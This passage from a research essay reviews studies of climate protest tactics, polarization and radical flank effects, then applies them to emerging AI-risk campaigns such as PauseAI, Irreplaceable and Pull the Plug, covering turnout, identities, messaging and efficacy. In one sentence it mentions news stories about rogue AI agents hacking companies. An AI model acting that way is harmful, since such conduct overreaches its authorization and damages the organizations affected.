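The gap between the parties may overstate how differently they react to protest, because people are poor judges of what changes their minds. A Republican who never supported climate policy has little support to lose, and may choose "decreases" to express disapproval of the protesters. Experiments, which compare people who read about different kinds of protest, show much smaller political differences. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which reactions to extreme protests depended little on people's ideology.

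A movement can also widen a political divide by attracting one side without repelling the other. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) cites an American experiment by Bugden in which peaceful protest and civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accept that humans cause climate change.

Surveys that follow the same people over time are better at detecting a growing divide. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, analysed a survey that questioned 832 people before the protests and followed them up during and after. Opinions about disruptive protest diverged, with the typical distance from the average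 answer growing by about a third of a standard deviation. Opinions about environmental problems did not diverge, and average concern rose slightly.

Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment in which 1,441 people saw either news about the protests or an unrelated video. Reactions depended partly on how strongly people saw themselves as environmentalists, but apparently not on whether they were left- or right-wing. Activism may therefore divide environmentalists from everyone else, but not along party lines.

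Kenward took part in the protests and Extinction Rebellion commissioned the surveys, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers registered most of their predictions in advance, but not those about polarization. Still, there is little evidence that activists cause partisan division. Party leaders may be more responsible than activists for the American divide, since their supporters would have heard their views with or without a protest movement.

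### Does hopelessness lead to confrontation?

Activists could also harm their movement by choosing confrontational tactics. In 2011, Tausch and colleagues argued that people are drawn to such tactics when they feel contempt for their opponents and have little hope of winning by accepted means. Becker and Tausch reason that angry people want their opponents to behave differently, so they protest in ways that leave room for reconciliation, while people who feel contempt have given up on their opponents and see no relationship worth protecting. They also reason that people who think their group is powerless have little to lose by breaking the rules.

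Tausch and colleagues tested this in three one-off surveys that measured intentions or attitudes, not behaviour. The first surveyed 332 German students during a campaign against tuition fees. The table shows how each motive related to students' willingness to take three kinds of action.

| Motive | Lawful action, such as demonstrating | Blocking a highway or university buildings | Violence, such as arson |
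|---|---|---|---|
| Anger about the fees | More willing | More willing | No clear link |
| Contempt for supporters of the fees | No clear link | No clear link | More willing |
| Belief that students could stop the fees | More willing | More willing | Less willing |

Low group efficacy was associated with willingness to use violence, but not with willingness to join blockades. Students who were willing to block a highway had much the same motives as those who were willing to march. The link with violence depends on very few people, since average willingness to use it was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 7.

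The other two surveys covered 156 Muslim students in India and 466 British Muslims. Contempt predicted support for violence in both, but the results for efficacy were mixed. Low efficacy had no reliable link with this support in India, while British Muslims who felt poorly represented in the political system were more supportive of violence against military targets, but not against civilians. Climate protesters block roads far more often than they attack people, so these surveys give little reason to think that hopelessness explains their tactics.

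Uysal, Drury and Acar (2025), in *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’*, challenged the theory that people turn to confrontation when they lose faith in peaceful protest. They used one-off surveys of 3,415 people in Germany, 114 Kurds in Turkey and 304 Scots. In all three, people who believed in confrontational tactics were more likely to have used them or to be willing to. With other beliefs held constant, people with less faith in peaceful protest were less inclined to confrontation in Germany and Scotland, and no more inclined to it in Turkey.

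The German result is weaker than its sample size suggests because the survey questions used to measure belief and participation were nearly the same. Respondents counted as believing in unauthorized demonstrations if they said they would join one to influence politics, and the measure of participation was whether they had ever joined one.

The Turkish result supports the theory more than Uysal, Drury and Acar suggest. Kurds with less faith in peaceful protest were more willing to take confrontational action (a correlation of −0.28). The link disappeared when the researchers controlled for several other beliefs, including whether violent protest is legitimate. But if losing faith in peaceful protest makes violence seem legitimate, controlling for that belief removes part of the effect they were looking for.

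Uysal, Saavedra and Drury (2024), in *Beyond normative and non-normative*, reviewed 37 studies from after 2010 and found that largely the same factors predict confrontational and lawful action: identity, efficacy, injustice, emotions and norms. They also object to the usual practice of calling confrontational tactics "non-normative", because people disagree about which tactics are acceptable and can change their minds.

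*Navigating the boundary between ‘normative’ and ‘non-normative’ collective action* (Dixon, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of protesters in Bristol who pulled down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in 2020 and threw it into the harbour. Researchers would usually class this as property damage, but 61% of the city's residents supported the statue's removal, and a court acquitted the four people who stood trial.

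Participants may also not see a clear line between the two kinds of action. In *Normative and Non-Normative Collective Action Facing Repression in a Democratic Context*, Zúñiga, Asún and Louis studied a regional movement in Chile and found that peaceful and confrontational acts formed a single repertoire. According to Dixon and colleagues, hope, pride and solidarity did more than contempt to keep people involved in that movement.

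The studies disagree partly because they measured "efficacy" differently. Tausch and colleagues asked whether people thought their group could succeed or felt that the political system represented them. Uysal, Drury and Acar asked mainly whether particular tactics work. An activist can believe that the movement is losing and that a blockade might still help, so both sides could be partly right.

Committed activists seem more open to confrontation, regardless of how they rate their chances of success. In the German climate surveys by Uysal and colleagues, activist identity predicted willingness to take both lawful and confrontational action. Lucarini and colleagues found that identifying as Italian, by contrast, was associated with less belief in confrontational tactics.

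Activists may also misjudge how the public will react. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* reports that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected these tactics to win popular support. In the paper's three experiments on public reactions, such tactics reduced support.

### What disruption does to public support

In most experiments, disruptive protest makes people think less of the protesters, but results differ on whether it harms the cause. Feinberg and colleagues found in five of their six experiments that extreme protests also reduced support for the movement's central aim.

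*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found the same in a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Participants in the main conditions learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for the group, support for climate policies and willingness to join the movement, which matters most for recruitment. These drops grew larger as the actions became more extreme.

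In June 2023, Joly and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 1,700 people in Germany. Participants read a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in the others they blocked the street beside it. People disliked the blockade, but it had no clear effect on their support for the protesters' demands.

The German experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 570 people reading each version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the French researchers divided their sample evenly between four protests and a control group, they could have detected a drop of about 0.10. The German participants, whom Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an email list, were also unusually sympathetic. Those who read about the protest in the park rated it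 8.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11.

Experiments also leave out one of the main reasons for disruption, getting attention, because they have every participant read about the protest. Outside an experiment, most people would never hear about a small peaceful rally. During the London protests, the share of people who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 48%. In polls that Kenward and Brick cite, the share of the public who named the environment as one of the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% to 27%.

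But people's average intention to take part in activism did not change. In the accompanying experiment, this intention fell very slightly among people who read a *Daily Mail* article about the protests and rose very slightly among those who watched a video made by Extinction Rebellion. Neither the article nor the video affected belief in what people can achieve by working together. The protests attracted attention and perhaps concern, but there is little sign that they drew many new people into the movement.

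### Can radicals help moderates?

Disruptive protesters may make other groups look reasonable, even if they make themselves unpopular. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that tested it, with 2,772 people in total.

In the climate experiment, participants read about an invented group that either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows their average ratings, out of 100, of the moderate group.

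| Rating of the moderate group | First group was peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act on its behalf | 48.9 | 53.1 |

These differences are small, between 0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues found that the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and they think this led people to identify with it more. The effect did not depend on which party participants supported, and there was no sign that support for climate policy in general fell.

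In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by only 0.24. Radical aims reduced support for the radical group even more. Support for a group that wanted to end all human use of animal products was 1.93 points lower than for one that wanted better conditions on farms, and the radical aims did not reliably raise support for the moderate group.

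Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably made the contrast unusually clear. Outside an experiment, a movement's opponents may persuade the public that the groups are very similar. The French experiment found no benefit to a more moderate group.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, compared surveys from before and after protests in 2022 by Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organization, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). Ostarek and colleagues link the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

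This is better evidence about real protests than an experiment with invented groups, but other climate news could have contributed to the rise. The Climate Emergency Fund funds disruptive protest, so it has a reason to emphasize favourable results. Support for Friends of the Earth is also only an opinion, which is very different from joining the group.

### Few people strongly or many people weakly?

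A movement may have to choose between appealing to a narrow identity that strongly motivates a few people and a broad one that weakly motivates many. Suppose 500 people in a town see themselves as climate activists and 20,000 as residents worried about flooding. If 40% of the activists and 1% of the residents come to a meeting, each identity brings in 200 people. The activists may be more willing to do demanding work afterwards, but many more residents than activists could still be persuaded to come.

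Surveys support the first half of this picture fairly well. In the pooled studies described earlier, identifying with a movement or a pro-environmental group predicted action better than identifying with a broader or neutral group. This may be partly because taking part makes people feel like activists.

There is less evidence that broad identities lead many people to act. A large group does little for a movement unless its members think that acting is normal for people like them, as SIMPEA predicts. The patriotic message in the American megastudy is a promising example, since it increased letter writing by linking environmental protection to an identity that most participants already had. But none of these studies offered a narrow identity to some people and a broad one to similar people, then compared how many took part.

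A movement can also use both kinds of identity in separate organizations, so that committed activists could keep their own group without asking every newcomer to adopt its identity. Experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest this arrangement might even help the moderate organization, although the French results make that doubtful.

The experiments on protest varied what activists did or wanted, not how strongly they identified with their group. A strong identity therefore puts people off only if it leads activists to adopt unpopular tactics or aims, and the evidence that it does so is correlational. Activists who identify strongly with their group but stick to lobbying the local council may put off very few people.

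## Who acts on AI risk now, and as members of which groups?

Americans are about as likely to express concern about AI as about global warming. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac University poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet the main AI protests that autumn drew from two dozen to about a thousand people each.

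### How many people protest?

PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems, marched through London on 21 November 2026. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout in the hundreds. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both put it at about 1,000. Mills adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest so far. PauseAI's London march in February had drawn more than 300 people.

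On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, a campaign for democratic control of AI, marched the same route from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both Mills and Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, put the turnout in the hundreds.

American protests have been smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a software conference on 17 September. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026), more than 100 people gathered outside the AI company Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

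The most ambitious attempt to mobilize Americans was a national walkout on 20 October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded its organizer, the nonprofit Irreplaceable, and launched it in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. At SUNY Purchase, a state college near New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If each of the 50 places drew 20 to 60 people, the national total was 1,000 to 3,000, but this is only a guess from two rallies, and a few well-attended campuses could have raised the total a lot.

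Students were willing to walk out for other causes that month. On 8 October, hundreds joined a walkout against sexual violence at UCLA, and students at more than 200 campuses took part nationwide, according to Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). Three days before the AI walkout, an estimated 7 to 9 million people joined the No Kings demonstrations against President Trump, according to *Millions Join No Kings Demonstrations for Free and Fair Elections* in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint. That estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be hundreds of times the likely turnout for the AI walkout.

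The polls probably exaggerate how much people care about AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). People can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast but rarely think about it. AI may have become a higher priority since then, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned publicly about the technology in September 2026.

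The campaigns are also young. Two people took part in PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Irreplaceable had about two months to prepare its walkout. In the Dutch peace movement study described earlier, only people the organizers had targeted took part. Most people who worry about AI have probably never heard from an AI campaign.

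Marches are also an incomplete measure of collective action. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organizing over copyright, jobs and creative control. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days in September. If at least 20,000 people signed up, no more than one in 20 of them came to the November march.

### Which "we"?

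The campaigns disagree about whom AI threatens. The table compares how they describe the people they want to recruit. It draws on news reports and two sign-up pages: Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* and Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*.

| Campaign | Who "we" are | What threatens "us" |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Humanity | Loss of control over AI, and extinction |
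| Irreplaceable | "The people", as opposed to technology bosses | Loss of jobs, privacy, neighbourhoods and lives |
| Pull the Plug | "Ordinary people", and several groups within them | Misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage and undemocratic control |
| Artists' campaigns | People who make creative work | Loss of copyright, jobs and creative control |

News reports show what each campaign is asking people to identify with. They can't be used to test SIMCA's predictions, because they can't show how strongly protesters identify with these groups or whether protesters expect to win.

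PauseAI's "we" includes everyone, but humanity is hard to identify with because there is nobody outside it to compare it with, as Fritsche noted about climate change. AI might provide that comparison. A placard at the December march in London read "Stop AI before it stops us", which presents humans and AI as opponents. A study could test whether thinking of AI as an outsider makes people identify more with humanity.

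Irreplaceable's "we" has a more familiar opponent in AI companies. In the five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. AI fits SIMCA better than climate change does because only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, which gives anger an obvious target, whereas most people add to global warming. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told Foot that his group's demand is easier to meet than those of climate campaigners because it doesn't require people to stop using energy. Still, people who rely on a chatbot at work may not see the company behind it as an enemy.

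Parents and local residents are two other possible groups. In the same survey, 52% of parents were worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. At the San Francisco walkout, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In SIMCA's terms, living near a planned data centre would be an incidental disadvantage, so confidence in their group may matter more to these residents than to people campaigning for a global treaty.

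Some of the most committed activists have a background in science. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer with PauseAI because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist in Germany. About a decade earlier, Schmidt had thought nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that others would deal with it if somebody did. Many worried people who don't take action may think the same.

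Rehman and Schmidt seem to have formed their opinions before they found a group, as EMSICA would predict. They are unusual enough that journalists wrote about them, so we can't infer much from their stories about how most people join.

### Forming a group or borrowing one

The social identity model of collective action (SIMCA) starts with people who already belong to a group. Nurses have a union and students have a campus, but being threatened by AI is not an identity people already share. A campaign about a new threat has to form a group around it or work through existing ones.

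PauseAI has mainly tried to form a new group. People join because they share a view about advanced AI, which makes it an opinion-based group of the kind EMSICA describes. Forming such a group takes time, and PauseAI needed three years to grow from two protesters to about a thousand.

Irreplaceable has mostly drawn on organizations that focus on other issues. Its page for the walkout lists 22 partner organizations, only three of which seem to work mainly on AI. The table classifies most of the 22.

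| Kind of group | Partners in the walkout |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Campus Climate Network, Food & Water Watch |
| Young people | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future |
| Community organizing | Make the Road States, New York Communities for Change, Popular Democracy in Action |
| Women | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Workers | National Nurses United |
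| AI | Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, Evitable |

Borrowing has advantages because these organizations already have mailing lists and experienced organizers. Many of their members also have activist friends, and having such friends predicted willingness to act in every activist sample that Pliskin and colleagues studied. Nobody has to adopt a new identity such as "AI activist", which might put some people off.

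Pull the Plug lets people march under an identity they already have. On the sign-up form, they choose a bloc: climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student or other. Someone can march down Whitehall as a trade unionist without joining an AI group.

Because these identities are not about AI, they may do little to motivate action on it. In the pooled environmental studies, identification with a group that had no clear link to the environment was only weakly related to environmental behaviour. A nurse may be devoted to her union and still ignore a walkout about AI unless she thinks opposing AI is something nurses do. The union's leaders can quickly add its name to a web page, but changing what members expect of one another takes much longer.

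Religious groups show how an existing identity might acquire a norm about AI. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited supporters to the December march on the grounds that people of faith have an important contribution to make. It pointed out that Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. For a committed Catholic, the encyclical might do more to make AI a concern for "us" than leaflets from a new campaign would. But Green Christian was already an environmental group, so its support is not evidence that churches in general will follow.

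Two rallies in San Francisco provide a crude test of whether the partners increased turnout. The Stop the AI Race rally outside the software conference in September drew about two dozen people, and so did the walkout with 22 partners a month later. Both were on weekdays, but they were in different parts of the city, and many partners may have been busy with the midterm elections two weeks after the walkout. KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) describes how the No Kings coalition devoted the weekend before the walkout to voter turnout. Two small rallies can't show that borrowing fails, but they suggest that a long list of partners doesn't guarantee a large number of participants.

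No Kings was a coalition of existing groups, including a teachers' union and the American Civil Liberties Union, and it drew large crowds across the country. People in those groups presumably already saw opposing Trump as part of belonging to them. It had also held three earlier rounds of protest, so people knew what to expect and could assume that others would come.

The AI walkout relied heavily on an existing identity, that of students. Irreplaceable listed 22 sites before the event, and 19 were colleges or universities. Students are a broad social category with no settled view on AI, and many use it in their work. The walkout against sexual violence shows that people can still mobilize as students. That walkout followed national attention to an alleged gang rape at another university, so students could easily imagine the victim as one of them.

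The choice of partners may also affect who feels welcome. Most of the walkout's partners are on the political left, while the concern in the AP-NORC poll crosses party lines. If conservatives come to see opposing AI as a progressive cause, the coalition that makes recruitment easier now could later limit the movement's growth. This risk is speculative, since there is little evidence that climate activists caused the partisan division over climate change.

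### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Campaigners also disagree about which danger should bring people together. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns should talk about jobs and children, because warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They give three psychological reasons why such warnings fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or clinging to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic, and they have trouble engaging with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives.

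To test their advice, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message an average of about 3.3 times.

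Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it came last in all groups. CiudadCCS reports that most of the people at PauseAI's November march were young.

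The method is a sensible way to compare messages, since people who must choose between them can't call them all compelling. But it can't show how many people any message would move to act. Suppose most people find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction, but the jobs message persuades 10 people in 10,000 to come to a meeting and the extinction message persuades 100. The jobs message would win the test despite bringing in a tenth as many people. The test also had no control group, so even the best message may not have made anyone keener to act.

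Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from taking part in collective action. In the British chatbot experiment described earlier, the strategy that most changed people's attitudes was the least effective at getting them to sign a petition.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. Without it, mental health would have scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as the best about as often as the worst. The three messages about extinction may just have been poor ones, and others might have done better.

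A more basic problem with the finding about jobs is that people in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is close to what relative deprivation researchers call personal deprivation, which predicts collective action poorly. A campaign about jobs would have to get people to see job loss as a threat to a group they belong to, and a trade union is better placed to do that than an advertisement.

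Trippenbach and colleagues work for two advocacy organizations, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and a campaign agency, Blue State. Organizations that help design public campaigns have an interest in showing that the right message matters. But the researchers also take extinction risk seriously and want policies to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

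They also used the five-country survey to sort people into 20 segments by attitude, and they recommend two as especially promising. One, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", covers an estimated 20 million people who use AI enthusiastically, worry about its risks and protest more than average. These segments may be useful for deciding whom to contact, but they are not groups in the psychological sense, because people who don't know they belong to a segment can't feel loyal to its other members or learn what those members expect.

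Trippenbach and colleagues also found that women and people on lower incomes were the most concerned about AI, and suggest that these people see it as part of a wider system that doesn't work for them. Tech-Positive Urbanites, by contrast, tend to be highly educated. The people with the strongest grievance may not be the most likely to protest, which is a familiar problem for grievance-based explanations of protest.

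### The case for naming extinction

Events since the message test give campaigners some reason to talk openly about extinction. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Miller described the effect as "suddenly the message clicks", and according to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days.

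Signing up is real behaviour, which the message test did not measure, but it takes little effort. The figure appeared in a local newspaper that gave no source for it. Stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies appeared at about the same time as the warnings, and they may have alarmed people more than an estimate of the chance of extinction. That would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people respond to vivid, present harms.

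Who gave the warning may also have mattered more than what it said. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about extinction is harder to dismiss than an unsigned sentence in an online survey that says the same thing.

Turnout doesn't suggest that extinction is the worst theme for getting people to protest. PauseAI's march about extinction was at least comparable in size to the December march, which focused on present harms, offered people a choice of blocs and had Extinction Rebellion as an organizer. The protest outside Anthropic, which was also about losing control of AI, was several times larger than the broader walkout rally outside OpenAI. These four events differed in many other ways, including the publicity around Anthropic's stock market debut, and four is a small sample. But they are consistent with the idea that a theme most people find uncompelling can still mobilize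 a committed minority.

Irreplaceable presents the campaign for a nuclear freeze as its model, and points out that a million people filled New York's Central Park in June 1982. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was a concrete danger because two cities had suffered nuclear attacks and millions of people could remember the bombing of the Second World War. If they are right, extinction should become a more effective theme as AI systems cause more serious incidents, and a test from October 2025 may already be out of date.

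Their argument about death is less convincing. They suggest that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, but the Quinnipiac poll shows that most Americans will at least say they are worried about human survival. The experiments that Masson and Fritsche reviewed suggest instead that reminders of a threat strengthen whatever norms a group already has. Warnings about extinction might then work well among people who see acting on AI risk as normal for their group, but strengthen others' belief that the risk is science fiction.

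Some sceptics think the warnings are a marketing ploy, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Others suspect manoeuvring between the United States and China. Miller told Foot that the suspicion is understandable but that many leading scientists share the concern. The marketing theory doesn't fit PauseAI very well. A company trying to create a movement would presumably have hired more than two people, and PauseAI's British branch held its first protest outside an AI company's office three years before the September warnings.

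The suspicion could still hurt campaigns that ask people to distrust AI companies. Irreplaceable tells supporters that the people, rather than "big tech CEOs", should decide the future of AI, but its page relies on quotations from the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI to show that AI is dangerous. A supporter who accepts the first point may wonder why they should believe the quotations. The page also quotes Coxon, a safer witness because someone who has resigned has less to gain.

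A campaign can warn about several dangers at once. Irreplaceable asks people to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and puts warnings about extinction next to complaints about lost jobs and damage to the climate. This gives almost everyone a reason to join, but it could also leave people unsure what the group stands for. The message test didn't measure the effect of combining themes because it presented each one separately.

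The choice of theme also affects what the people it mobilizes will want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who mobilize over everyday harms will demand policies that reduce AI risk in general. But a law that protects jobs or keeps chatbots away from children does not necessarily slow the development of more dangerous systems. A union member who marched to save her job may reasonably stop campaigning once her employer promises not to replace her, but that promise would achieve little for someone who marched to prevent extinction.

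## Could people come to believe that acting together on AI works?

Pollsters often ask Americans whether AI worries them, but rarely whether the public could change how it develops. The closest questions they ask are about personal control and trust in institutions. In a 2025 survey for Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of US adults said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their own lives, and 13% said they had a lot. About six in ten wanted more control.

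Americans don't expect much from the government or AI companies either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly.

Neither survey measured group efficacy. The question about control is closer to personal efficacy, and distrust of both government and companies could lead someone either to organize or to give up. The Yale and George Mason survey asks people directly what they could achieve together on global warming. Campaigners would learn more from asking the same question about AI than from another poll on concern.

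The answers might resemble those in a small study of local politics, *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026). In it, 35 of 72 participants agreed that people who speak at council meetings can influence the council, and 19 disagreed. Participants rated their own ability to understand and influence politics about half a point lower than speakers' influence on a five-point scale. People may thus believe that speaking up works but doubt that it would work for them.

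### Can anyone stop the race?

The most direct challenge to group efficacy is the claim that nobody can stop the race to build advanced AI. If American companies slow down, the argument goes, Chinese companies will overtake them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed a slowdown for this reason.

The argument works even on people who think AI is dangerous and that a campaign could change their own government's policy. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of winning a national slowdown and a 10% chance that other countries would then follow, which makes the combined chance 4%. Persuading them that the campaign is stronger, so that 40% becomes 60%, raises the combined chance to only 6%. Persuading them instead that an international agreement is more likely, so that 10% becomes 30%, raises it to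 12%. The experiments on hope described earlier are consistent with this, since believing in the group made people more willing to act only if they thought change was possible.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the arms-race story as a political tool against regulation. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The story could still be true, even if it is convenient for companies. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that belief in a race can help cause one, because China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

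Most Americans don't put competing with China on AI first. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. These polls don't measure whether people think careful development is possible, and someone can want it while believing that China makes it futile.

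Campaigners could point out that people in other countries want rules too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that China, the UK and the US had the highest agreement that AI requires regulation. But people who want regulation may not want a slowdown, and China's government doesn't have to win elections, so public opinion may influence it less.

On its page for the October walkout, Irreplaceable answers the race argument with the example of the nuclear freeze movement. It says that experts called a freeze naive, but that after the 1982 march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The example is relevant because it also involved a rival power, but the history is more complicated. The two governments never adopted the freeze, and they didn't sign their treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles until 1987, after the Soviet leadership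 had changed. The movement may have helped, but it is hard to know how much.

A race between companies in one country should be easier to stop, because a single law can bind all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. If the companies would rather slow down but each fears losing ground, not all of them would oppose a campaign for a common rule. A national law would still not bind companies in other countries.

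### Few decision-makers, little time and no agreed goal

A handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI is moving power away from workers and towards companies and employers. Because so few companies make these decisions, campaigners have an obvious target, but most people can't influence the companies through a job or a vote in them.

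Employees have some leverage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) cites the staff protests that halted Google's work on Project Maven, a US military AI project. An engineer who threatens to leave may have good reason to believe that their participation counts. Outsiders depend more on governments, whose reach is limited. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with European privacy fines, and it has no offices in the European Union and no assets there to seize.

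Short timelines could also weaken people's belief that acting together can work. Climate campaigners expect to work for decades. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who fears that AI could cause extinction within two years, believes there is still time to change course, according to Huck. Others with the same fear might conclude that it is too late to start a movement. Uysal and colleagues tried to test how people react to an imminent climate catastrophe, but their articles failed to change what readers expected, so the question remains open even for climate change. A campaign that tells its supporters they have two years also risks having to explain in the third year why it was wrong.

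But collective action can grow quickly. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports 58 local restrictions on data centres in 2025 and 534 in the first ten months of 2026.

The last obstacle is disagreement about what success would be, because people can hardly judge whether their group will reach its goal if they don't know what the goal is. PauseAI wants a treaty, Irreplaceable wants a freeze, and some towns only want a developer to leave. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes that protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use, so it is often unclear which technology the protesters oppose.

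One advantage of vague aims is that supporters can find something to celebrate. After the movement against the Iraq war failed to change government decisions, its most committed supporters stopped judging it by that standard. An AI movement with many aims could keep its members' confidence in the same way, but it could also lose sight of whether it is reducing the danger.

### What has public pressure changed?

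Data centres are the best place to look for results, because councils, developers and voters leave records. By October 2026, according to Miklian, local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions. In the November elections, voters favoured restrictions on all 42 ballot questions specifically about data centres, 32 of which were binding. The median vote for restriction was 77%.

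*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different count from Miklian's. The one vote that data centres didn't lose was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects in general. Miklian probably left Harwood out because he counted only questions specific to data centres.

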